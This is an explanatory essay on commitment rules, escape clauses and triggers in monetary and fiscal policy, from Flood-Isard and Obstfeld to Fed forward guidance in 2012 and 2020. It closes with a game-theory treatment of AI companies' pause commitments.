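In their model, society's loss is the square of the gap between actual and desired output, plus the square of inflation. Suppose output normally falls 3 short of the desired level, and each year a shock moves it by anything from −8 to 8, with every value equally likely. Their formulas then give these results.

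| Policy | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully contingent rule, if anyone could write it | 0 | 19.7 |
| Zero inflation, overridden when the shock is larger than 4 | 1 | 24.0 |
| Discretion | 3 | 28.7 |
| Zero inflation always | 0 | 30.3 |

The mixture beats both simple alternatives because it lets the bank cushion the largest shocks while keeping expected inflation much lower than under discretion. But if output normally fell short by 8 or more, the temptation to stimulate would be so strong that society would do better to forbid overrides. Flood and Isard also warn that their argument does not excuse announcing a rule and then ignoring it, as some central banks had done with their money-growth targets.

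### What an override should cost

To stop the bank from calling every year abnormal, Flood and Isard would penalize it for each override, perhaps through smaller bonuses or lengthy testimony to Congress. Suppose that holding to the rule under a shock of size *s* causes the bank a loss of *s*²/2, and that the penalty for an override is equivalent to a loss of 2. The bank will override the rule when *s*²/2 exceeds 2, which happens when *s* is above 2 or below −2. If shocks follow a standard normal distribution, the bank will override in about 4.6 percent of periods. With a penalty of 0.5 it would override in about 32 percent of periods, and with a penalty of 4.5 in about 0.3 percent.

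Temptation distorts this calculation. If the bank always wants a little more stimulus than the rule allows, it might treat a bad shock of 1.5, or a good shock of 2.5, as a shock of 2. It will then override the rule in about 7 percent of periods, nearly always to add stimulus. To make it wait for a bad shock of 2, society would have to raise the penalty for overriding to about 3.1. But society rarely knows how strong the temptation is, and Flood and Isard expect that it will have to find the right penalty by experiment.

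Susanne Lohmann applied the same idea to delegation in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government appoints Rogoff's conservative banker but can override him if it accepts a penalty. She showed that the best penalty is positive but finite. With no penalty, the government still controls policy and the appointment achieves nothing, but if the government can't override the banker at all, he will let even a catastrophic shock hit output almost in full.

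The government in Lohmann's model never has to override the central banker, because he gives way just enough to keep his independence. In the numerical example, a shock of 3 would cause the government a loss of 4.5 if the banker did nothing, so it would accept a loss of 2 to override him. If he offsets a third of the shock, the remaining loss is exactly 2 and the government has no reason to step in. A central bank that departs from its usual policy in a crisis may therefore be protecting its independence.

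A heavy penalty for overriding a rule deters governments from doing so, but it also makes them reluctant to commit to it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, describe the penalty for breaking a promise as a key reason policymakers avoid strong exchange-rate commitments.

### When only the bound party can see the trigger

If a central bank may exceed its inflation target whenever its confidential forecasts show a slump coming, it is likely to forecast slumps too often. A **trigger** is **observable** if the other parties can see whether it has occurred, and **verifiable** if somebody can prove this to an outside enforcer. A confidential forecast is neither, and nor are the unpublished results of a safety test that an AI company runs on its own model.

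Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, made private information central to the debate about rules. The best policy is a rule based on the state of the economy if everyone can see that state, but if only the central bank can see it, the bank can keep claiming that its private information justifies a stimulus. One rule he considered sets a target for average inflation over two periods, so a bank that claims an emergency in the first must deliver lower inflation in the second.

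Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2002), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found that for a broad class of economies the ideal arrangement is only a cap on inflation, although Canzoneri had expected it to be complicated. The central bank can choose any inflation rate below the cap without explaining its choice.

In an example based on their model, the ideal inflation rate varies between −4 and 4 percent, with every rate equally likely, and only the bank knows this year's ideal rate. Unemployment is 1.5 points too high whenever inflation matches expectations. The loss is half the sum of squared excess unemployment and the squared gap between actual and ideal inflation.

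| Arrangement | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best contingent rule, if people could see what the bank sees | 0 | 2.46 |
| Cap of 1 percent | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| Discretion | 1.5 | 3.58 |
| Zero inflation always | 0 | 3.79 |

The cap works because the bank would be tempted only to overstate the need for inflation. It rules out high inflation but lets the bank choose lower inflation, and society can enforce it by observing inflation without knowing the reasons for it. The cap should be tighter when the temptation is stronger. If unemployment were 4 points too high instead of 1.5, the best cap would be zero and would bind every year, leaving the bank no discretion.

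Savers face a similar problem: a person who wants to dip into her savings may have a real need or may just be giving in to temptation. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) showed that the best commitment for her always includes a minimum level of saving and that, under certain assumptions about how her needs vary, she needs no other restriction. The same reasoning supports a simple limit on government deficits. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov) corrected part of this work by showing that the best contract sometimes also includes a penalty that benefits nobody, such as requiring the saver to burn money.

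### Checking the excuse

Caps are harsh on people with truly exceptional needs. If an outsider can check the excuse at a reasonable cost, the rule can include an **escape clause**. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) study a manager who knows what his division needs but always wants to spend more. When an audit is cheap enough, headquarters does best by letting him spend freely up to a cap and request an audit if he needs much more. If the audit supports him, he gets the right amount for the company, which is still less than he would like.

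Auditing everyone is never worthwhile. If being short by *s* costs the company *s*²/2 and an audit costs 2, an audit can be worth its cost only if the manager is at least 2 short. Auditing the largest requests also disciplines managers below the cap, because they can't get a bigger budget just by claiming a bigger need. When audits are more expensive, headquarters can sometimes do better by auditing only mid-sized requests. But it then has to let the largest spenders overspend unchecked, and Halac and Yared show that this arrangement fails if headquarters cannot commit to such wasteful decisions.

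Trade agreements have the same structure. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) write that World Trade Organization members may set any tariff below a negotiated cap but must demonstrate special circumstances before exceeding it.

Germany has made the escape clause in its borrowing limit more precise. Until 2010 the government could exceed the limit to correct a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe almost any recession. The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve both its use and a plan for repaying the extra debt. The Federal Constitutional Court can also review how the clause is used. In November 2023 it stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, a decision that helped bring down the governing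 coalition a year later.

According to International Monetary Fund figures reported in Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (2022), the number of countries with fiscal rules rose from seven in 1990 to 92 in 2015, but governments kept within their limits only about half the time. Halac and Yared study how to set a deficit limit when society can impose only limited penalties, and those penalties hurt society as well as the government. They find that the best rule is a single limit with no penalty below it and the largest available penalty above it. Graduated penalties are worse because they restrain the government less for the harm they do to society.

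Such a rule can work well even if the government sometimes breaks it. If penalties are weak and severe shocks are rare, society does better to set a tight limit and let the government break it and accept the penalty in the worst years. A limit loose enough that the government would never break it would restrain spending too little in ordinary years. If severe shocks are common, the limit should be looser, because otherwise society would repeatedly bear the harm of the punishments. A country that acquires stronger penalties should tighten its limit at the same time.

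A penalty also needs somebody willing to carry it out. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) models a case with no outside enforcer. The punishment for breaking the deficit limit is a period of overspending that later governments have reason to go along with, and discipline returns once a government has respected the terms of that punishment. This resembles the year of distrust in Barro and Gordon's model. A breach can also outlast the emergency, as it did in Chile, where the government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, during the global recession, and the next administration went on ignoring it.

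### When people expect the escape

A central bank's decision to use an escape clause can also depend on whether people expect it to. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) studied countries that had fixed their exchange rates but could devalue in an emergency, at some political harm to the government. If workers think a devaluation is likely, they demand higher wages to make up for the higher prices it would bring. If the government then holds the exchange rate, firms have to pay those wages without being able to charge more, and unemployment rises, which gives the government a stronger reason to devalue.

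The earlier numerical example can include this effect. Suppose that every devaluation is 4 units, and that holding the exchange rate costs the government (*s* + *e*)²/2, where *e* is the devaluation people expect on average. Devaluing still costs the government 2. Like Obstfeld's own examples, this one leaves out the possibility of the government raising the value of its currency.

| Chance of devaluation that people expect | Average devaluation expected | Government devalues if the shock exceeds | Actual chance |
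|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.12 | 1.88 | 3% |
| 97% | 3.88 | −1.88 | 97% |

Both expectations come true. The economy, the government and the cost of devaluing are the same in both rows, but in the second row even a mildly favourable shock leads to a devaluation.

In one of Obstfeld's examples, the same political penalty for devaluing can lead to either a 13.5 percent or a 44.6 percent chance of devaluation in each period. The first outcome is better than a permanently fixed rate, and the second is worse. Making the policymaker somewhat less inclined to fight unemployment added a third outcome, in which the government nearly always devalued, although Obstfeld had expected the change to reduce the problem. He thinks a country at serious risk of one of the bad outcomes may do better without an escape clause.

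Twenty months after he wrote this, Britain faced the problem. It had joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990, promising to keep the pound above about 2.78 German marks. The system's escape clause let members agree to change their exchange rates. After reunification, Germany raised interest rates to control inflation, and Britain had to keep its own interest rates at 10 percent during a recession. Most British mortgages had variable rates, so any further increase would quickly hurt voters with mortgages.

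On September 16, 1992, as traders sold huge quantities of pounds, the British government raised its interest rate to 12 percent and announced 15 percent for the next day. The pound stayed at its floor in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. Traders could see that a government in a recession would not keep rates at 15 percent for long, so they took the announcement mainly as a sign of how hard the promise had become to keep. Britain left the mechanism that evening, and Italy followed. By the end of January 1993, British interest rates had fallen to 6 percent.

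Economists disagree about whether expectations caused the crisis. Britain was in recession and its currency was arguably overvalued, so it might have had to leave anyway. But Andrew Rose and Lars Svensson, in *European Exchange Rate Credibility before the Fall* (1994), found little sign in interest rates that markets expected a crisis until late August. France is better evidence for Obstfeld's view. Its inflation was lower than Germany's, yet traders attacked the franc repeatedly until August 1993, when the mechanism's members widened the permitted band from 2.25 to 15 percent on either side. France did not loosen policy much afterward, and by the end of the year the franc was back near its old range, so France probably had not badly needed to devalue.

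Switzerland had the opposite problem, because investors wanted too many francs. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency to stop the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. A bank defending a weak currency eventually runs out of foreign money to sell, but the Swiss bank could create as many francs as it needed, so it was in no danger of being forced out in a day, as Britain was. Its foreign currency holdings gradually grew, however, and by the end of 2014 they were worth about 500 billion francs, roughly three-quarters of a year's national output. The bank stood to lose heavily on them if the franc ever rose.

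The Swiss National Bank had published no condition for ending its floor on the euro's value in francs, because investors who knew the condition would have bought francs as soon as it was close to being met, forcing the bank to buy even more euros. On January 12, 2015, the bank's vice-chairman called the floor a cornerstone of monetary policy. Three days later the bank abolished it, and the franc briefly rose by about 30 percent against the euro. Several currency brokers that had relied on the floor failed, and hundreds of thousands of Polish households with mortgages in francs suddenly owed much more in zlotys. When an institution cannot announce its escape clause in advance, the people who rely on its commitment bear this risk.

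### Suspending gold in wartime

The gold standard may have had the most successful escape clause, though nobody formally wrote it. Governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed rate, but often stopped during major wars. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland, in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), interpret this as a **contingent rule**, under which a government could suspend the exchange and print money to pay for a war, provided it later returned to gold at the old rate.

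Britain suspended gold convertibility in 1797, during its wars with revolutionary France, and restored it at the old rate in 1821. The United States suspended convertibility during the Civil War and restored it in 1879, after years of falling prices that hurt farmers and other debtors. Barro thinks the return at the old rate was probably an important part of enforcing the rule. Investors will lend to a wartime government whose currency has lost value if they expect a return to the old rate to restore that value.

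A war makes a good trigger for an escape clause because everyone can see it and few governments would start one to justify printing money. Barro recommends limiting exceptions to well-defined events like this, even though that rules out some useful responses. But the clause did not cover every breach. The United States left the gold standard in peacetime in 1933, and the Gold Standard Act failed to protect people who had signed contracts payable in gold.

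Fischer is less inclined to call this a rule, since countries left gold and returned to it at their own discretion. The period after the First World War supports him. Britain returned at the old rate in 1925, suffered high unemployment and left again in 1931. France returned at about a fifth of its old rate. Governments had followed the rule as long as they were willing to accept the falling prices it required, and they were less willing once many more of the people who lost their jobs could vote.

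### Triggers written into budget law

In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to eliminate the federal deficit by 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the year's target by more than $10 billion, automatic spending cuts would reduce it to the target. The table gives the targets and the actual deficits, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target as revised in 1987 | Actual deficit |
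|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |

The trigger depended on a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, so the government could avoid cuts by making optimistic assumptions or moving a military payday into a different year. Deficit growth after the forecast did not trigger cuts. The law originally gave the final judgment to the comptroller general, who heads an auditing agency that works for Congress. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that an official whom Congress could remove may not exercise this executive power. Congress then gave the job to the White House budget office, which had an interest in the outcome.

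By 1990 the law would have required cuts of more than $80 billion. Congress replaced the deficit targets with limits on its own spending and tax decisions. These limits were easier to enforce because a recession can widen the deficit without any action by Congress.

Medicare, the US health programme for older people, had a trigger that was much harder to manipulate. Under a 1997 law, a formula reduced doctors' fees if total spending on their services rose above a target linked to economic growth. The formula cut fees by about 5 percent in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws to stop later cuts before repealing the formula in 2015. The postponed cuts accumulated, so by the end doctors faced a 21 percent reduction, which hardly anyone wanted. Each override made the next one more likely, much as in Obstfeld's model, but here the accumulated cuts made the rule harder to follow even without any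 change in people's expectations.

The European Union limits its members' deficits to 3 percent of national output. Martin Larch and Stefano Santacroce, who built a database of compliance with the EU's fiscal rules, found that governments met them only a little over half the time between 1998 and 2019. The EU has never fined a country for an excessive deficit. It did fine Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018 because regional authorities had misreported their finances, which suggests that governments find it easier to punish one another for misreporting than for exceeding the deficit limit.

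In March 2020 the EU first used its general escape clause, which applies in a severe economic downturn. Nobody doubted that the pandemic had caused one, but it was harder to decide when to end the exception. The EU's output had recovered to its earlier level by the end of 2021, but governments kept the clause in force until the end of 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. Since 2025 members have also been able to use a national escape clause to spend up to an extra 1.5 percent of output on defence each year for four years. Sixteen of the 27 members had obtained it by late 2025. The extra spending may well be justified, but an exception that covers most members for four years is almost a new rule.

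### A test for triggers

A good trigger is measurable, hard to manipulate, judged by someone other than the bound party, and timely. "A severe downturn" isn't measurable unless the rule states how large a fall in output counts as severe. Dwyer, in *Rules and Discretion in Monetary Policy*, points out that even a rule with predetermined exceptions requires somebody to decide whether the economy is in a recession. A numerical threshold leaves less to that person's judgment, and it is just as useful for ending an exception as for starting one.

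Numbers can be false, though. In October 2009 a new Greek government estimated that year's deficit at about 12.5 percent of output, more than three times the figure its predecessor had reported in the spring. The people who compile the number should therefore be independent of the people bound by the rule. Whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred should be independent too, and must be safe from dismissal for an unwelcome decision.

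A condition that can be verified quickly is often less reliable or easier to manipulate. In the United States, a committee of academic economists decides when recessions begin. It is independent and waits for reliable data, but it did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. An escape clause that depended on its announcement could not have been invoked for the first year. A forecast is available sooner but is easier to manipulate, as happened under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. One compromise is to act on an early estimate from an independent forecaster and correct the response when better data arrive.

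Even a trigger that meets all four requirements settles only whether the condition has occurred. Medicare's formula came close to meeting them, since officials outside Congress calculated it every year from published data, and there was little doubt about when fees were supposed to fall. But Congress could still cancel each cut with an ordinary vote, and doctors gave it a reason to every time.

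## Central banks' conditional promises about interest rates

To honour Medicare's formula, Congress had to cut doctors' fees. A central bank can honour a promise about interest rates by doing nothing. It announces that it will leave its rate near zero until some condition holds, and keeps its word by not raising the rate sooner. Central banks call such announcements forward guidance. They came to rely on it after the financial crisis of 2008, when many had already cut their rates almost as far as they could. (A rate cannot fall much below zero, because people can hold cash instead of lending at a loss.)

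### Why promise to be late?

In *It's Baaack*, Krugman (1998) explained the gain from such a promise with the case of Japan, where short-term interest rates were below 1 percent and the economy had stagnated since 1991. If an economy needs a real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) of −2 percent to reach full employment, and the bank's rate is at zero, people must expect 2 percent inflation. If they trust the bank to keep prices stable, the real rate cannot fall below zero. Printing money doesn't help, because people expect the bank to withdraw it as soon as prices start to rise.

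Barro and Gordon's policymaker could not convince people that inflation would stay low. In Krugman's model, people are too sure that it will, so he concluded that the central bank has to "credibly promise to be irresponsible".

The promise works through expected interest rates. People deciding whether to build a house usually consider the rate on a loan lasting several years rather than the overnight rate. That loan rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates that lenders expect over the life of the loan. If lenders expect two years at 0 percent and then three at 3 percent, the rate on a five-year loan is about 1.8 percent. If the central bank convinces them that it will wait one more year before raising rates, the loan rate falls to about 1.2 percent immediately, although the overnight rate hasn't changed. Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal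 Monetary Policy*, add that expected inflation further reduces the real cost of borrowing, and that people who expect higher incomes in the recovery spend more now.

In their main example, the natural rate of interest (the real rate that keeps output at its normal level) drops from 4 percent to −2 percent, and each quarter it has a 10 percent chance of recovering. If the bank aims for zero inflation throughout, output falls 14 percent below normal and prices fall by 10 percent a year. A permanent 2 percent inflation target would prevent the slump, but inflation would continue after the natural rate recovered. A promise to keep the bank's rate low for a limited time after the recovery avoids most of the damage without permanent inflation. If the natural rate stays negative for fifteen quarters, the best policy keeps the bank's rate at zero for five more.

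A two-period version shows why the bank will later regret this. Suppose the natural rate is −2 in the first period, when the bank's rate is stuck at zero, and returns to normal in the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, let

```
output gap now = next output gap + natural rate
                 + expected inflation − interest rate
inflation now  = output gap now + expected inflation
```

The loss in each period is again inflation squared plus the output gap squared. Without a promise, the bank sets both to zero in the second period, so both are −2 in the first. If it promises to hold its second-period rate half a point too low, output and inflation are each 0.5 above target in that period. In the first period, the output gap shrinks to −1 and inflation rises to −0.5.

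| | First-period loss | Second-period loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Promise, kept | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Promise, broken after people believed it | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

Spending and prices respond much more strongly in this example than they do in practice, but real central banks also face the temptation to break their promise. Once the economy has recovered, a low rate only causes unwanted inflation, and the bank in the example can reduce its loss by 0.5 if it raises the rate.

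Eggertsson and Woodford trace any lack of credibility to doubts about whether a central bank will want to hold its rate at zero, since nobody doubts that it can. They recommend that the bank target a path for the price level and stick to it in ordinary times, so that people have seen it make up for past misses before its rate reaches zero. Krugman later wrote, in an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, that even a credible promise might do nothing if the natural rate is permanently negative, because there may be no normal future in which the bank could create the promised inflation.

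### Is it a promise or a forecast?

In January 2012 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep its rate exceptionally low until "late 2014". Investors could take this as a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner, which would be a reason to spend more, or as a prediction that the economy would still be weak in late 2014, which would be a reason to spend less.

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, gave the two readings the names still used today. **Delphic** guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and the bank's probable response. **Odyssean** guidance, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, is a commitment to a future action that the bank may not want to take when the time comes.

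If the Fed commits itself to higher rates than people expected, forecasters should predict more unemployment and less inflation, but if it reveals that it expects a stronger economy, they should predict the opposite. Campbell and colleagues measured each surprise by how much interest-rate futures moved when the Fed issued a statement, and compared it with changes in a survey of professional forecasters. Between 1994 and 2007, whenever the response was clear enough to measure, forecasters became more optimistic about the economy after hearing that rates would be higher than expected, evidently because they took the Fed's statement as a forecast of a stronger economy.

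In a follow-up, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) estimated what the Fed knew that others did not. They took the Fed staff's confidential forecasts, which the Fed publishes years later, and subtracted the private forecasts made at about the same time. The difference explained about a fifth of the movement in expected interest rates a year ahead, and that fifth accounted for all of the puzzling optimism.

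The remaining four-fifths could include real commitments, news about the more distant future, or changes in what investors charge for risk. The researchers then used a model of the economy to estimate what would have happened after 2008 without Odyssean guidance. They found that the guidance did more harm than good at first but helped from late 2011, when the Fed began naming dates. This evidence is weaker because they assumed that all guidance in the model was Odyssean. They also worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, whose president, Charles Evans, co-wrote the 2012 paper and was the main advocate of the Fed's next step.

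### Two unemployment thresholds

Evans wanted the Fed to name conditions instead of dates. He proposed keeping the rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent. In December 2012, the Fed adopted a version that was more cautious about inflation. It expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25 percent at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, its projection of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5 percent, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed steady (Federal Reserve, 2012).

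The Bank of England followed in August 2013. In the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), its rate-setting committee said that it intended to leave its rate at 0.5 percent at least until unemployment fell to 7 percent. Any of three "knockouts" would cancel this guidance:

- The committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher.
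- The public's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored.
- A separate committee responsible for financial stability judged that low rates threatened it and that regulators could not contain the threat by other means.

Both banks called their number a threshold, meaning that they would start to consider raising rates once unemployment reached it. Neither number was a **trigger** in the sense used so far, and even a knockout would not have raised the Bank of England's rate automatically. The rules therefore restricted the banks only until a threshold or knockout was reached, and left them full discretion afterwards.

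Unemployment reached both thresholds much sooner than the banks had forecast.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| When the bank first expected to reach it | During 2015 | After mid-2016 |
| When unemployment fell below it | April 2014 | The three months to February 2014 |
| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 |
| Unemployment at the first rise | 5.0% | 4.3% |

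By December 2013 US unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair, told reporters that the numbers were "thresholds, not triggers", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013). The Fed now expected to hold its rate near zero until "well past" the point where unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. A reporter asked why he did not name a lower number. Bernanke answered that the Fed also wanted to look at hiring, job vacancies, wages and how many people had stopped looking for work, and could not reduce these to one unemployment rate.

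In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, the Federal Reserve (2014) dropped its unemployment threshold and said its intentions had not changed. One committee member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new wording because he thought it weakened the credibility of the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent.

The Fed predicted its own behaviour better than it predicted unemployment. Projections published by the Federal Reserve show that in December 2012, 13 of its 19 policymakers expected the first rate rise in 2015, and it came in December 2015. Someone who had mistaken the threshold for an automatic trigger for raising rates would have expected the rise about 20 months too early.

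Britain's forecast was further off. In August 2013 the Bank of England expected unemployment to stay above 7 percent until the summer of 2016, as City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported, but unemployment reached 7 percent in about half a year. It probably fell so quickly because output per worker did not recover. Suppose output grows by 2.5 percent a year and the labour force by 0.7 percent. If output per worker grows by 1.5 percent a year, employers need only 1 percent more workers each year, and unemployment takes nearly three years to fall from 7.8 to 7 percent. If output per worker does not grow, employers need 2.5 percent more workers each year, and the same fall takes about six months.

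Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, had chosen unemployment as the threshold with this uncertainty in mind. He argued that if productivity recovered, unemployment would fall slowly and the Bank could safely keep its rate low for longer. By the same reasoning, a fast fall in unemployment should have signalled that the economy had less room to grow. But when unemployment did fall fast, the Bank judged that the economy still had spare capacity. In February 2014 it replaced the threshold with a plan to use up that capacity over the next two to three years, which left outsiders with no single number to check.

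Professional forecasters seem to have understood that reaching the threshold would not automatically trigger a rate rise. By January 2014 they expected unemployment to fall to 7 percent sooner than they had before, but they had not brought forward their expected date for the first rise, according to the minutes of the Bank of England (2014). Traders brought theirs forward by a few months. In June, Carney added to the confusion by saying that rates could rise sooner than markets expected, and a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend. The Bank did not change rates until August 2016, when it cut them.

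These episodes provide little evidence about whether a central bank will keep an Odyssean promise, because both banks could keep rates low without giving anything up. Inflation stayed below 2 percent in the United States for most of the period and fell to about zero in Britain in 2015. The Bank of England had not tried to make such a promise. Its 2013 document mentions Krugman's idea only in a footnote, as something guidance could do in theory.

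### The promise of 2020

The Fed came closer to Krugman's advice during the pandemic. In August 2020 it announced that after inflation had been persistently below 2 percent, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time. It also said it would respond to employment below its maximum level, but no longer to high employment alone. In September it promised to keep its rate near zero until employment had reached the level it considered the maximum and inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on track to moderately exceed 2 percent for some time.

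This differed from the 2012 rule, and the difference proved important. The 2012 rule let the Fed reconsider as soon as either unemployment or projected inflation crossed its threshold. In 2020 the Fed had to wait until both the employment and the inflation conditions were met, so high inflation alone was not enough. It also committed to waiting for actual inflation, not a projection. The only **escape clause** was a general statement that it would adjust policy if risks emerged that could impede its goals.

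| Month | Inflation over the past year | Unemployment | What the Fed did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 1.4% | 7.9% | Made the promise |
| March 2021 | 2.6% | 6.0% | Most officials projected no rise before 2024 |
| June 2021 | 5.4% | 5.9% | Most officials projected a rise by the end of 2023 |
| December 2021 | 7.0% | 3.9% | Dropped the inflation condition as satisfied |
| March 2022 | 8.5% | 3.6% | Raised its rate for the first time |

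(Inflation here is the consumer price index. The Fed's target uses a different index, which rose somewhat less.)

Under the 2012 rule, the Fed could have reconsidered near-zero interest rates in early 2021, when unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. It might still have waited, as it did in 2014.

Economists disagree about how much of the delay to blame on the promise. In *The Forward Guidance Trap* (2023), Athanasios Orphanides, a former governor of Cyprus's central bank, blames it for most of the error. Eggertsson, whose work with Woodford supplied much of the theory, and the former Fed vice chair Donald Kohn argued in 2023 that the new framework contributed to the late response. Christina and David Romer reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after studying what policymakers said at the time. Blinder blames a bad forecast that private economists shared.

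A rough calculation with Taylor's formula helps to compare these explanations. One version of the formula adds together inflation, a normal real rate of 0.5 percent, half the gap between inflation and 2 percent, and half the output gap. In mid-2021 inflation excluding food and energy was about 3.5 percent. If output was 2 percent below normal, the formula gives an interest rate of 3.75 percent. With the 2.1 percent inflation that Fed officials were projecting for 2022, it gives 1.65 percent. On these numbers, the bad forecast explains a little over half of the gap between the formula's rate and zero, and the promise and the new emphasis on employment could explain the rest.

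But the answer depends on how weak officials thought the economy was. The country still had 6.8 million fewer jobs than before the pandemic. If officials believed output was 5 percent below normal, the formula gives a rate close to zero using their inflation forecast, and they did not need a promise to justify waiting.

The delay was also effectively shorter than the dates suggest. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, pointed out in June 2022 that the interest rate on two-year government bonds had risen by about half a percentage point between September and December 2021, as investors anticipated the Fed's change of course. He considered this equivalent to two ordinary rate rises. Because investors respond to the rates they expect, guidance can speed up tightening as well as prolong a stimulus.

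### What did keeping it cost?

The Fed kept its 2020 promise, at least on its own judgment of when employment had reached its maximum. In Eggertsson and Woodford's example, the bank has to accept only a few tenths of a percentage point of inflation afterwards. The Fed faced far more because inflation in 2021 came largely from events its promise was not designed for, including shortages of goods and a surge in energy prices, on top of heavy government spending.

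The Fed's promise did not cause most of the pandemic-era inflation. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), attributed most of the early surge to price shocks, which the Fed could not have prevented by raising rates a few months sooner. The Bank of England started raising rates three months before the Fed, in December 2021, and British inflation still reached 11.1 percent the following October, though Britain was more exposed to the rise in gas prices. The promise probably delayed the Fed by some months and made inflation somewhat worse. It may also have forced the Fed to raise rates faster once it started, by more than 5 percentage points in 16 months.

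Australia's central bank lost trust when people took its forecast for a promise, even though it had not broken its stated condition. In 2021 the bank said that it would not raise its interest rate until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 percent, and that it did not expect this before 2024. Many home buyers remembered only the date. The bank raised its rate in May 2022, with inflation at 5.1 percent, and in November its governor, Philip Lowe, apologized to people who had borrowed because of what it had said.

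In August 2025 the Fed dropped the promise to make up for low inflation from its framework and returned to aiming for 2 percent regardless of past inflation. It also removed its reference to employment shortfalls, but said that employment could sometimes exceed its estimate of the maximum without threatening price stability. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said there had been "nothing intentional or moderate" about the inflation that followed the 2020 announcement. His successor, Kevin Warsh, had argued in a 2025 lecture that forward guidance has little role in normal times.

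With rates well above zero, the Fed gives up little by dropping the promise now. But Eggertsson and Woodford wanted central banks to practise making up for missed targets in ordinary times, so that people would believe them in a slump. If the Fed's rate falls to zero again and it promises to tolerate higher inflation later, investors will know that it made such a promise once before and then removed it from its framework.

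## Commitments among rivals

A **pause commitment** is a company's promise to stop or delay developing a product if a stated condition holds. Whether the company keeps the promise depends partly on whether it expects rivals to carry on and take its customers. Investors who hear a central bank's promise about interest rates, by contrast, only have to decide whether to believe it.

### Two games that look alike

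Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both continue, and a firm that pauses alone gets 0. The two tables differ only in what a firm gets by continuing alone. (A's payoff comes first.)

| Continuing alone brings 5 | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Continuing alone brings 3 | B pauses | B continues |
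|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. Continuing brings A 5 instead of 4 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if B continues, so A continues whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2.

The second table shows an assurance game, in which each firm wants to pause if the other does. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should pause when *p* is at least 2/3. If each firm is only 60 percent sure that the other will pause, both continue, although both would rather pause together.

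The remedy depends on which game the firms are in. In the assurance game, convincing each firm that the other will pause is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that is certain its rival will pause still gains 1 by continuing, so the firms need a penalty or a conditional commitment.

It is hard to tell from executives' statements which of the two games their firms are playing. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. The remarks fit both tables, since a joint pause beats a joint race in each. It would be more revealing to ask what a firm would do if its rivals had already stopped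 and could not restart.

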